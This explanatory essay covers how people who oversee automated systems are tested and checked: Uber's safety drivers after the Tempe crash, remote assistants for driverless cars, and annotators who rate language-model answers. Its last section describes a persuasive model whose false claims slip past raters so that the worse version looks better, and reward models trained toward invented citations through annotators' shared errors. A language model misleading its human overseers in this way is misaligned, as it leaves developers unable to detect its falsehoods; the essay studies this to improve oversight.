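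Even then the system gave no immediate warning. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent violent reactions to false alarms, and the operator was supposed to deal with any real emergency in that second. The operator looked up about a second before impact. An alarm sounded with 0.2 seconds left, and she began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on the pedestrian was in the area that a driver normally scans. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Investigators were uncertain when a driver would first have noticed the pedestrian, so they estimated that an attentive operator had between two and four seconds to see her and start to respond.

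About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. One event proves little, but she did respond when the car alerted her, whereas she had to notice the pedestrian herself.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a reliable machine less closely than one should. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient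 oversight of testing. The NTSB explains accidents and does not assign blame.

Uber also relied more on the operator because it had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid radar interference with Uber's driving system. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system active, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

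### A bad choice or an impossible job?

One reading of the case is that Uber's screening failed to catch an unsuitable operator. She set up the phone before the car left the garage, and the show was already playing when she reached the public road, so her distraction did not follow a long spell of boredom, as the vigilance decrement would predict. Uber had covered the phone rule in training and repeated it on posters near the drivers' lounge, and she had signed a general agreement to follow company policies. Someone who breaks a rule this deliberately may be unsuited to unsupervised work, and little in Uber's screening apart from the record checks and the interview could have revealed that.

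It is much less clear that a better entry test would have excluded her. Personality questionnaires are the obvious candidates, but by Sackett and colleagues' figures, someone who scores in the top half on even a work-related measure of conscientiousness has only about a 58 per cent chance of performing in the top half on the job. A questionnaire might have slightly improved Uber's workforce on average, but it would have been a poor way to identify an operator who would watch television at the wheel.

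On the other reading, no entry test could have kept an operator attentive under these conditions. The NTSB leaned towards blaming the conditions, but did not say that selection was useless. It called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and cited research in which people were worse at detecting failures when a system rarely failed. Operators had good reason to think this system reliable, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The board had also found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two earlier crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018. Bruce Landsberg, its vice chairman, attributed the operator's behaviour to the 73 trips that had gone well.

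But complacency is an inference. Investigators measured her glances only on the final trip, so they could not show that her attention had declined as her trust in the system grew. She might have used her phone from her first solo shift, or started after months of careful work. The other 18 violators do not resolve this either, because both poor selection and bad working conditions would produce violators.

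Recordings of many operators over several months could have helped to separate the explanations. If a few people had accounted for most of the phone use from the beginning, selection would look like the main problem. If most operators had started out attentive and become less so, especially after October 2017, working conditions would be the more likely cause. A mixture is plausible, since a monotonous job without checks may tempt everyone while only some people give in.

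A single crash cannot show which of these accounts is right, how well Uber's tests predicted performance on the job, or what share of its operators should not have passed. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and investigators examined this one so closely because she had crashed. The case does show that a person can pass a knowledge test, a realistic simulated task and a supervised period on the road and still not oversee reliably. It is also good evidence that Uber had little chance of discovering that it had wrongly passed an operator once that person was working alone. Under either account, the company needed to check what its operators did when they were alone.

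### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018. By then it had commissioned internal and external reviews, and the external reviewers had recommended periodic unannounced checks on operators. The table compares Uber's new arrangements with its old ones and with the rules for test drivers in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

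| Measure | Uber at the time of the crash | Uber from December 2018 | California's test-driver sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two | A test driver in the driver's seat |
| Training | At least three weeks | At least three weeks, with 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before operating a test car | Manufacturer's own programme, no minimum length |
| Tests | Written and driving tests, final exam | Written and driving tests, annual recertification | None specified |
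| Medical examination | Not among the hiring standards | Similar to the federal one for commercial drivers | None specified |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 | Limits for heavy commercial vehicles only |
| Checks on attention | Recordings, rarely reviewed | Camera with immediate alerts | Duty to stay aware or monitor, no method specified |

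Uber's training still lasted at least three weeks, but the new course gave more time to distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres and communication between the two people in the car. Existing operators had to complete at least 30 more hours of training. Uber also turned its phone and disciplinary rules into separate documents for each operator to sign, and began carrying out the drug tests its policy had always required.

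Better training could help an operator recognise a hazard or take over more smoothly, but it is a less obvious remedy for this crash because the operator already knew the phone rule and had practised looking for jaywalkers. The second person, the shorter shifts and the new camera relate more directly to what went wrong. The second person, in the passenger seat, now handled the tablet and helped with monitoring, so the driver no longer had a reason to look away from the road.

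The camera system sounds a chime when the driver has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The chime might have come too late to interrupt the operator's last glance away, which lasted about five seconds and ended one second before impact. But more than 23 minutes earlier she had looked away for 26.5 seconds, and a supervisor could have learned of that glance in time to stop the car. Operators who know that a long glance triggers a report also have a reason not to use their phones while driving.

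Any improvement in Uber's safety record afterwards would be hard to attribute to more attentive operators, because other changes the company had introduced could have made the cars much safer. It had confined testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At the braking rate police measured at the crash site, a car needs roughly 70 feet to stop from 44 mph but 23 feet from 25 mph. Uber had also reactivated Volvo's emergency braking, programmed its own system to account for jaywalkers and removed the one-second delay.

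### Rules and guidance for test drivers

At the time of the crash, Arizona had no specific requirements for tests with an operator inside the car, and it had added none by November 2019. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to apply for permission and explain how they would manage the risk of inattentive operators. The Tempe crash significantly influenced guidance that Pennsylvania published in July 2018. Under that guidance, developers testing above 25 mph had to use two people or give a lone operator enhanced training. Permits were voluntary, but all six developers then testing in the state had obtained one, and all six used two operators.

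California concentrates instead on drivers' records and manufacturers' training programmes. The state announced the adoption of its current rules on April 28, 2026, in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A test driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one point for specified violations and no fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for driving under the influence disqualifies a person for ten years. The manufacturer must immediately remove anyone who stops meeting the conditions.

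The manufacturer must also certify that each driver is competent and has completed its training programme. The programme must include instruction at the wheel from an experienced driver and practice in recovering from hazardous situations, but the California DMV's minimum requirements for it do not include an exam. The same rules require remote drivers and remote assistants to be assessed on their knowledge and their readiness for the particular task. Test drivers may therefore face a weaker formal testing requirement than remote staff, although manufacturers can set their own exams, as Uber did.

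California's rules require a test driver either to be aware of the driving situation or to monitor the vehicle actively, and to be able to take control immediately. An operator absorbed in a television show would not meet this requirement. But the test-driver sections leave the manufacturer to detect such behaviour, and they do not require a second person or a camera that tracks attention. In those respects, Uber's arrangements after the crash were stricter than California's current minimum.

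SAE International, which develops technical standards for vehicles, has also written voluntary guidance, first published in 2015 as J3018. Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers* describes that edition as largely ignoring backup drivers, but the NTSB said it gave an intermediate level of guidance on their training and oversight. The current edition, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), covers test drivers inside the vehicle and excludes remote driving.

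In that revision, SAE International incorporated the work of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and upgraded J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice. The consortium's *Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight Procedures* (2019) covers oversight as well as selection and training. That is a sensible response to Tempe, where selection and training had followed a plan but checks after release were rare.

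SAE also recognises that the job changes as the technology matures. As Gardner Web reports, drivers of early prototypes have to intervene more often and need different skills from drivers of more advanced vehicles. California similarly requires manufacturers to match a driver's instruction to the driver's experience and the maturity of the system. A test passed on an early prototype may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on a later one, because an operator who is good at making frequent corrections may struggle when none are needed for hours.

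The reasons for adopting these measures are much stronger than the evidence that they improved attention. The NTSB concluded that Uber's second operator and real-time monitoring had begun to address its oversight problems, but it based this on the design of the measures, not on a comparison of operators' attention before and after. It also noted in 2019 that no comprehensive study had examined whether state regulations worked. The current version of California's regulations is only a few months old, so any study of its effects would have little data.

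Camera systems like Uber's could supply some of the missing evidence. A company could record glances for a few weeks without sounding the chime, then turn the chime on in a randomly chosen half of its cars and compare the two groups. The company would have to tell operators about the recording, and knowing about it might improve their behaviour. The cameras would also count an operator as attentive if she faced the road while thinking about something else. To find out what she noticed, the company could ask her to call out unusual events, such as a stopped school bus or an odd manoeuvre by the car, and compare her calls with the video of the road.

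## Remote assistants for driverless cars

When a company takes the safety driver out of its cars, nobody on board can correct the software's mistakes. The company relies instead on remote assistants, who work in an operations centre and answer requests from the cars. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies who these assistants were, how the companies trained and tested them, and how often they stepped in. He published the replies on March 31 with his staff's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene, and some described their training only in general terms, but the letters contain enough detail to compare how the companies qualify people for the job.

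### Advising a car and driving one

When one of Aurora's driverless trucks meets something like an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a remote specialist. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares these specialists with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The specialist offers information or a suggestion, and the truck's software acts on it only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the software should still bring the truck to safety, for example by pulling off the freeway.

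Five of the other companies describe much the same arrangement. At Motional, a car that meets unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends the assistant a proposed plan. The assistant approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo's letter, the car's software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an assistant answers. Waymo leaves collisions, police and towing to its most experienced assistants, the Event Response Team. The team also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo says it has used this tool only in training.

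Tesla gives its operators more power. They can change a car's path, move it a short distance at low speed and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then cannot exceed 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that operators can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

Even at 10 mph, remote driving takes a skill that advising does not, because the operator steers by a delayed picture. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at that speed travels more than four feet, can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla did not disclose its delay. It trains operators behind the wheel, but driving an ordinary car would not prepare them for the lag, and the company does not describe a test of remote driving. Tesla has since reported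 a crash, classified in its filing as a remote operator collision, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. The classification does not show whether the operator lacked skill or what test she had passed.

### What the seven companies require

The table shows what the companies disclosed, so a company may still use a step marked "Not disclosed". The information on Motional's licence rule comes from the company's later correspondence with Markey's staff.

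| Company | Driving licence | Knowledge test | Simulator work | Supervised live work | Requalification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence, five years' driving history | Coursework and skill assessments, no knowledge test described | Not disclosed | Shadowing and assisted practice, length not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | US licence | Yes, on policy and process | Yes, scored | Yes, first off public roads and then on them | Not disclosed |
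| Motional | US licence, with exceptions for disability | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, within a programme of about 60 days | Ongoing training, no retest described |
| Nuro | US licence | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | US licence held for three years | Evaluation after training, content not disclosed | Yes, followed by a scored evaluation | Not disclosed | Coaching after an error, no regular retest described |
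| Waymo | Valid licence, Philippine for staff there | Yes | Yes, with replays of real events | Yes, length not disclosed | Every six months |
| Zoox | Valid licence | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Regular performance tests, interval not disclosed |

Waymo and May Mobility describe the most complete qualification sequences. May Mobility scores trainees on their knowledge and their performance in simulations, and only those who pass go on to supervised work with live vehicles. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, then certifies each assistant separately for every type of request they will handle. Its software blocks assistants from using tools they aren't certified for. Certifying each type of request separately is sensible because someone who can tell whether a back seat is empty may be poor at planning a path around a fallen tree.

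A fuller description is only weak evidence of a better programme. Nuro says it has structured qualification programmes but withheld the details, citing security and confidentiality, so its tests may be as demanding as Waymo's. None of the seven companies disclosed a pass mark, the number of test items, how many trainees fail or how often they may try again. Without knowing the retake rule in particular, an outsider cannot tell how hard it is for a weak candidate to pass.

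The letters also contain no comparison of test scores with later accuracy, so the predictive validity of all these tests is unknown. Waymo could calculate it, because the company has certification results for each type of request and measures how often assistants answer correctly in live work. It would have to allow for range restriction, since it has live results only for people who passed.

A test for this job can go out of date. In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The cars have since become better at avoiding obstacles, and the share is now about 6 per cent. A test that matched the work in 2022 would now focus on a small part of it. Zoox gives its assistants extra training when it changes their tools or expands the area where its cars operate, which addresses this problem more directly than a fixed schedule does.

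### Checking assistants after release

Several companies routinely review records of their remote assistants' work. This is a clear improvement on Uber's practice before the Tempe crash, when managers seldom looked at an operator's recordings without a reason. Tesla audits randomly chosen requests and takes an operator off live work if it finds a gap in her knowledge. May Mobility records assistants' screens, and managers also watch them during shifts. When one of its reviewers finds a request that an assistant could have handled better, the company turns it into a training simulation.

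Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and retrains her before she returns. How well this works depends on how many mistakes the company finds. If an assistant gives one wrong answer in 200 and a reviewer checks 50 of her answers each month, the reviewer has a 22 per cent chance (1 − 0.995^50) of seeing at least one error in a given month and a 78 per cent chance over six months. Waymo has not published how many answers it checks. It does report that it randomly tests 45 per cent of assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months. If each selection is independent, about 91 per cent of assistants are tested at least once a year.

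Waymo judges assistants by correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks the number of successfully completed interactions and the time needed to connect and resolve a request. Speed is reasonable to want when a car is blocking traffic, but Gaube and colleagues' warning about productivity targets applies here, because an assistant under time pressure may answer before she has looked properly.

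Working hours also differ. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Laboratory experiments on vigilance support frequent breaks, but they studied people watching continuously, whereas remote assistants respond to requests. A company with long shifts could at least give part of its simulated task at the end of a shift, when the candidate is tired.

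This job also suits planted test cases unusually well. Waymo already trains people on recordings of real events. It could occasionally send a recording to an assistant on a live shift as if a car had just sent it, and a wrong answer would harm nobody. The company would have to make sure the recording looked like a live request and that enough other assistants were free for the real cars.

### The school bus in Austin

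The January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus is the best-documented case of a remote assistant's error. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus was picking up pupils at about 7:55 a.m. on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. The empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

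By the time the assistant answered "No" to the car's question about active signals, four other vehicles had driven past the bus. A fifth then followed the Waymo car past it.

Those four drivers may have misled the assistant, since moving traffic is usually a sign that nobody has to stop. But the NTSB has not reported what she could see or how long she took. If the traffic did mislead her, a qualification test should include scenes in which every other driver is doing the wrong thing.

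The preliminary account, dated March 3, 2026, does not mention the assistant's training, experience or licence. Waymo says in its letter that its system passes a request only to someone certified for that type of request, and that every assistant must recertify every six months. If the system worked as described that morning, the assistant had recently passed a test for this type of request.

She could then have been a false pass, or a good assistant who made a rare mistake. One answer isn't enough to tell which, so investigators would need her and her colleagues' results on other school-bus questions to see whether she did unusually badly. They would also need her screen recording from that morning to rule out a poor picture.

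An ordinary accuracy score could hide a weakness of this kind. If a test has 100 pictures of school buses and only 10 show active signals, a candidate who answers "No" every time scores 90 per cent but misses all 10. An examiner should set a much stricter limit on wrong "No" answers than on wrong "Yes" answers, because a wrong "No" can send a car past children who are crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" delays it for a minute or so.

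Markey's staff instead argue that this incident casts doubt on every company's assurance to the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. It does, but probably more for some kinds of advice than for others. When an assistant suggests a path, the software can compare it with what the sensors detect. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. In Austin the software had requested a fact that it could not determine reliably, and a clear lane gave it no reason to reject the answer. The assistant's reliability matters most for such questions, because the software has the least basis for correcting her.

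Better assistants alone might not have ended Waymo's trouble with school buses. The company had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Austin's school district alone documented 19 violations. The regulator has not said how many incidents involved an assistant, so the share due to human error is unknown. Waymo said it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

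### Is a driving licence the right minimum?

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. Roughly half of the assistants work in the Philippines, and these need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's staff consider this an unprecedented safety risk. They argue that a licence is the basic proof of competence for anyone who drives on public roads, and that assistants influence how cars behave there. They also argue that a foreign licence is no substitute because traffic rules differ between countries.

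Waymo replies that these assistants never drive the cars. It continuously checks that their licences are valid, requires clean driving records and B2 English on the European language scale, and trains them on local road rules. Only staff in the United States handle the most complex and urgent tasks. Futurism called the company's account refreshingly transparent but noted that it left out how often assistants have to step in.

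Both sides are partly right about knowledge. A person who has never lived in the United States may not know what drivers must do when an American school bus has its stop arms out, and an American licence exam is one way to make sure she has learned such rules. But Waymo can teach and test the same rules itself, for the cities where its cars run. An American licence also does not guarantee local knowledge. The assistant who answered the car in Texas was working in Michigan, and a driver may have taken her exam decades ago.

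A driving licence is weaker evidence of skill in this job than a simulated task made from real requests. A road test examines whether someone can control a car while sitting in it, but an assistant at Waymo or Zoox has to understand an unfamiliar scene from camera images and give a correct answer within seconds. The simulated task measures that ability much more directly. A road test is more relevant to Tesla's operators, who may have to steer, but it doesn't test driving with a delayed picture.

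Motional makes exceptions to its licence requirement for a limited number of remote assistants who could not get a US driving licence because of a physical disability. Someone who cannot operate a steering wheel and pedals may still be excellent at reading a traffic scene. A strict licence rule would exclude that person for a reason unrelated to advising a car.

Aurora states that requiring a licence also lets it check an applicant's driving record and reject people with serious offences. A record of drunk or reckless driving may reveal unreliability that no test of knowledge or skill would detect. A Philippine record could serve this purpose as well as an American one if it is equally complete.

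Markey's staff also object to the distance. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for centres abroad, compared with 150 for those in the United States. An extra tenth of a second each way would matter a great deal to a remote driver, but much less to someone advising a stopped car, who takes several seconds to look and reply. Unusually long delays could still be a problem, and Waymo's letter gives no worst-case figure.

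The Austin error came from an American centre, so it does not support Markey's case against overseas staff. It also does not show that Philippine assistants are equally good, since nobody outside Waymo knows how many wrong answers each location produces. Waymo could find out by giving both groups the same recorded scenes. It would need about 2,300 independent answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1 and 2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so it would need more than that, but a hundred assistants in each group could provide enough in an afternoon or two.

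### Who sets the standard

The United States has no general federal standard for remote assistance, as Markey's staff point out. However, NHTSA attached training and reporting requirements to the exemption it gave Zoox for its robotaxis. The regulator can therefore impose such conditions on one company without a new law. Zoox did not describe the training requirements.

California's current requirement to assess remote staff before they start a task goes further than most of what the companies disclosed. Before the state adopted it, Nuro and Zoox had told Markey about their duties under the earlier rules. Nuro said the state's DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Zoox said its training met the state's requirements for remote staff.

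Elsewhere, companies can follow voluntary guidance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the industry group that also wrote guidance on test drivers, published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023 that covers training. Aurora says it conforms to this practice. In 2025, Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, to audit its programme against the practice. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres watching training and daily work, and confirmed that the company followed the guidance. Such an audit can establish that a company gives the tests it claims to give, but not that people who pass them answer correctly afterwards. The Austin error followed within weeks of the end of the audit year.

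On the day he released the letters, Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote assistants. His office also announced that he would soon introduce a bill setting reporting requirements and standards for assistants' location, qualifications and communication delay (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Location and licences are attractive subjects for a law because a regulator could check them from personnel files. Reports on accuracy would be more useful for judging whether the qualification tests work. For example, a company could publish how many randomly chosen answers it had checked for each type of request and how many were wrong, with a separate count of wrong answers that let a car proceed. The frequency of intervention, which Markey's staff pressed for, would help readers estimate the total number of errors. An error rate of one in 1,000 means one wrong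 answer a week for a fleet that sends 1,000 requests a week, and 100 for a fleet that sends 100,000.

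## Tests for people who rate language-model answers

If an annotator prefers the worse of two answers from a language model, the developer may train the model to give more answers like that one, whereas a remote assistant's mistake affects one car.

A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator decides which is best. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers annotators will prefer, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with human feedback in 2022, and Meta did the same with Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators oversee the model by reviewing finished answers, and their choices shape the answers the public gets from the trained model.

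In the standard formula, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*A and *r*B, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If 60 per cent of annotators prefer a fluent answer that cites an invented court case to a plainer, correct one, the best-fitting reward model scores the false answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training pushes the language model towards inventing cases. Hiring ten times as many similar annotators would only make the developer more certain of the wrong score. If 60 per cent had chosen the correct answer and the rest had chosen the false one through carelessness, the correct answer would score higher by the same amount. Training can therefore work despite a good deal of random error, but not despite an error that most annotators share.

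Ratings also determine which failures a developer knows about. Suppose one version of a model makes false claims in 10 per cent of its answers, and annotators catch 80 per cent of those answers. A second version makes false claims in 12 per cent of its answers, but it is more persuasive, and annotators catch only half. The developer would record false claims in 8 per cent of the first version's answers and 6 per cent of the second's, so the worse version would look better.

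A test for annotators can measure agreement, accuracy or oversight. Agreement means giving the same rating as somebody else. Accuracy means being right by a standard that does not depend on the raters, such as whether a court case cited in an answer exists. Oversight means noticing an invented case during ordinary work, without being prompted to look for one, and rating the answer lower because of it. Agreement is the easiest to measure because it needs only a second rating.

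### Meta's four tests for Llama 2 annotators

In 2023 Meta disclosed the tests it had used to select annotators for Llama 2. The tests covered rating and writing, because annotators also wrote example answers for the model to learn from.

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Three timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
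| Guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| Quality judgements | 31 questions that involved grading answers and ranking several answers to one prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Production writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

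The language test is a sensible first filter, since someone who misreads an answer cannot judge it. The two writing exercises are less relevant to oversight, because a person who writes well may still miss a false claim in someone else's fluent prose.

The quality-judgement test is the closest to the work of rating answers, and it was strict. Candidates had to match the team on at least 27 of 31 questions (87 per cent). Someone who would agree with the team on 90 per cent of all such questions has an 81 per cent chance of passing. The chance falls to 23 per cent at 80 per cent agreement and to about 2 per cent at 70 per cent agreement.

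Whether 80 per cent is poor agreement depends on how often experts agree with each other. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), researchers independently recorded how published papers described their annotation work, and the researchers' entries matched 79.2 per cent of the time. If Meta's staff had agreed with one another only that often, an equally good new colleague would have failed the test about four times in five. Meta may have avoided this by choosing questions on which its staff all agreed.

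As Meta described them, none of the four tests required candidates to check a claim against a source, for example by looking up a court case.

Meta also had experienced content managers review annotations before using them. The reviewers could approve an annotation, edit it, or reject it with feedback, which resembles the supervision a new overseer gets on probation. Their listed criteria covered consistency with the conversation, following the prompt's instructions, writing quality, and forbidden content. Truth was not listed, although Meta had asked annotators to write truthful answers, so a reviewer could follow the criteria and still approve a well-written but false answer.

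### What agreement with staff selects for

The correct answer to some test questions depends entirely on the developer's policy. For example, Meta told annotators to put harmlessness above informativeness when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. Another company might set different priorities, and candidates have to learn their employer's. Agreement with staff is therefore a fair pass criterion for such questions.

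Scoring candidates by their agreement with Meta's team works less well for questions of fact. Suppose the team had been wrong about 10 per cent of such questions. A candidate who was always right, and so could correct the team's errors, would agree with the team 90 per cent of the time and have an 81 per cent chance of passing the 31-question test. A candidate who made exactly the same mistakes as the team would be certain to pass.

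Selecting annotators for agreement can remove random errors while leaving shared errors in place or even increasing them. Shared errors do the most damage in training because other annotators' choices do not cancel them out.

Agreement tests can also exclude people who interpret an answer differently for good reasons. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite research in which annotators' demographic backgrounds influenced what they judged offensive, and their social and political attitudes affected how they labelled sexism. If the people who wrote the answer key all had similar backgrounds, an examiner may mistake a candidate's knowledge of another culture for poor judgement.

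A developer could score policy and fact separately. The factual part would use claims checked against outside sources, and would include pairs in which the false answer was longer and more polished. Examiners could also ask candidates to explain any disagreements with the answer key, which would help them tell whether a candidate had misunderstood the guidelines or found a mistake in the key that needed correcting.

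### From 200 workers to eight

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) studied whether screening could produce better raters of machine-written summaries. The researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All were in the United States and had completed more than 1,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of at least 99 per cent.

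The workers first studied six criteria, such as whether a summary was faithful to its article, and explained the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries on every criterion, and the researchers checked these judgments against their own ratings. The last exercise included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, to catch anyone clicking without reading. Workers who made no more than one mistake could go on to an endurance task of about an hour, scoring 40 summaries on how well each captured the important points.

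| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Took the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Started the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |
| Finished the later rating job within a week | 8 |

Almost a third of these workers failed the attention check despite near-perfect approval records. Approval may be a poor measure of quality because the person paying for the work is often no better than the worker at recognising a wrong answer.

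Workers passed the endurance task just by finishing it, and one of the 12 who passed probably should not have. This worker usually submitted scores in less time than it takes to read the article, and agreement rose when the researchers removed the worker's ratings. The researchers found the problem only by examining the timing data. A perfect score on the qualification test hardly predicted who would finish the endurance task. Of the workers who started it, 4 of the 6 with a perfect score finished, compared with 8 of the 13 who had made one mistake.

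For the later job, workers compared summaries with a reference summary and rated how much information the two shared. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It was 0.534 for the eight screened workers who finished and 0.080 for 276 unscreened workers who met the same entry requirements.

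The test may not account for all of this large difference. The screened workers had also received training, practised on dozens of summaries and shown they were willing to finish long jobs. They completed 30 batches each, compared with about two for the unscreened workers.

Filtering out workers after the ratings were collected worked less well than screening them beforehand. A statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of ratings kept 19 per cent of the unscreened workers and raised alpha to 0.380. Stricter settings raised agreement further but left some summaries without any ratings. The screening cost $514 in total, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who passed both tasks.

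None of these figures shows that the screened workers' ratings were accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' ratings with experts' ratings on 50 randomly chosen questions. The rank correlation was 0.03, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the researchers could not draw a conclusion. The screening may have selected accurate raters, or only raters who made similar mistakes.

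Other results from the comparison also suggest that high agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The screened workers' ratings correlated significantly with those of a separate group from CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers find good annotators, but that group's correlation with the experts was only 0.08, with a similarly wide interval. GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, reached a correlation of 0.83 with the experts, so their ratings followed some pattern that could be learned. Passing the qualification test did not ensure that the workers had learned it.

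Zhang and colleagues also report that screened workers agreed with one another more than experts did on the endurance task. The best-matched pair of workers reached 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, another agreement measure corrected for chance, while the experts reached 0.27. The comparison favours the workers because 12 people form 66 pairs and three experts form only three, which gives the workers more chances of a high top score. Even without this advantage, higher agreement would not prove that the workers were better judges. Experts may disagree because they notice different real faults, and novices may agree because they all use the same simple rule, such as preferring longer summaries.

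### Harder tests for emotion in Thai speech

Researchers can measure accuracy more directly when they know the intended answer. Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*, recorded 200 actors whose directors had told them which emotion to express. Annotators listened to the clips and chose from emotions such as anger, sadness and frustration. The researchers counted a clip as accurate when a majority of its annotators chose the intended emotion. This standard is independent of the annotators, but it is imperfect because an actor may fail to sound frustrated.

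Applicants first watched a tutorial and labelled ten clips. They had to label at least five correctly and also name an animal whose sound the researchers had inserted into the video. The labelling part was good at excluding guessers, since someone choosing at random among five emotions would have about a 3 per cent chance of passing it. It was less effective at excluding mediocre listeners, because someone who recognises the right emotion half of the time would have a 62 per cent chance.

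The researchers had tried two versions of the test in pilots before settling on the final one.

| Trial | Test | Applicants who passed | Agreement (alpha) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | Ten clips and a trick question | 40.1% | 0.379 | 54.9% |
| Second pilot | Easier clips, plus three comparisons | 23.5% | 0.397 | 60.0% |
| Full project | The easier clips without the comparisons | 55.9% | 0.413 | 59.2% |

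In the comparison questions, applicants heard two clips and decided which expressed an emotion better. The second pilot made the test harder in that respect, made it easier in another, and added sound examples to the tutorial, so the researchers cannot tell which change, if any, raised accuracy. Each pilot had 350 clips. If these were separate samples, chance alone would produce a difference of at least five percentage points about one time in six.

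Comparing the second pilot with the full project is more useful, because the full project kept the easier clips and dropped only the comparison questions from the test. The pass rate more than doubled, agreement rose slightly, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. If the applicants were similar, more than half of the people who would otherwise have passed the pilot's test failed because of the comparison questions, and those who did pass were apparently not noticeably better annotators. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues suspect that the questions were too subjective. Adding such questions makes a test harder, but this helps an employer only if the people who fail would have done worse work.

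The project cannot show how much the final test helped either, because nobody who failed it went on to label clips. A developer could measure this by having a random sample of failed candidates rate old answers, excluding their ratings from training, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who passed.

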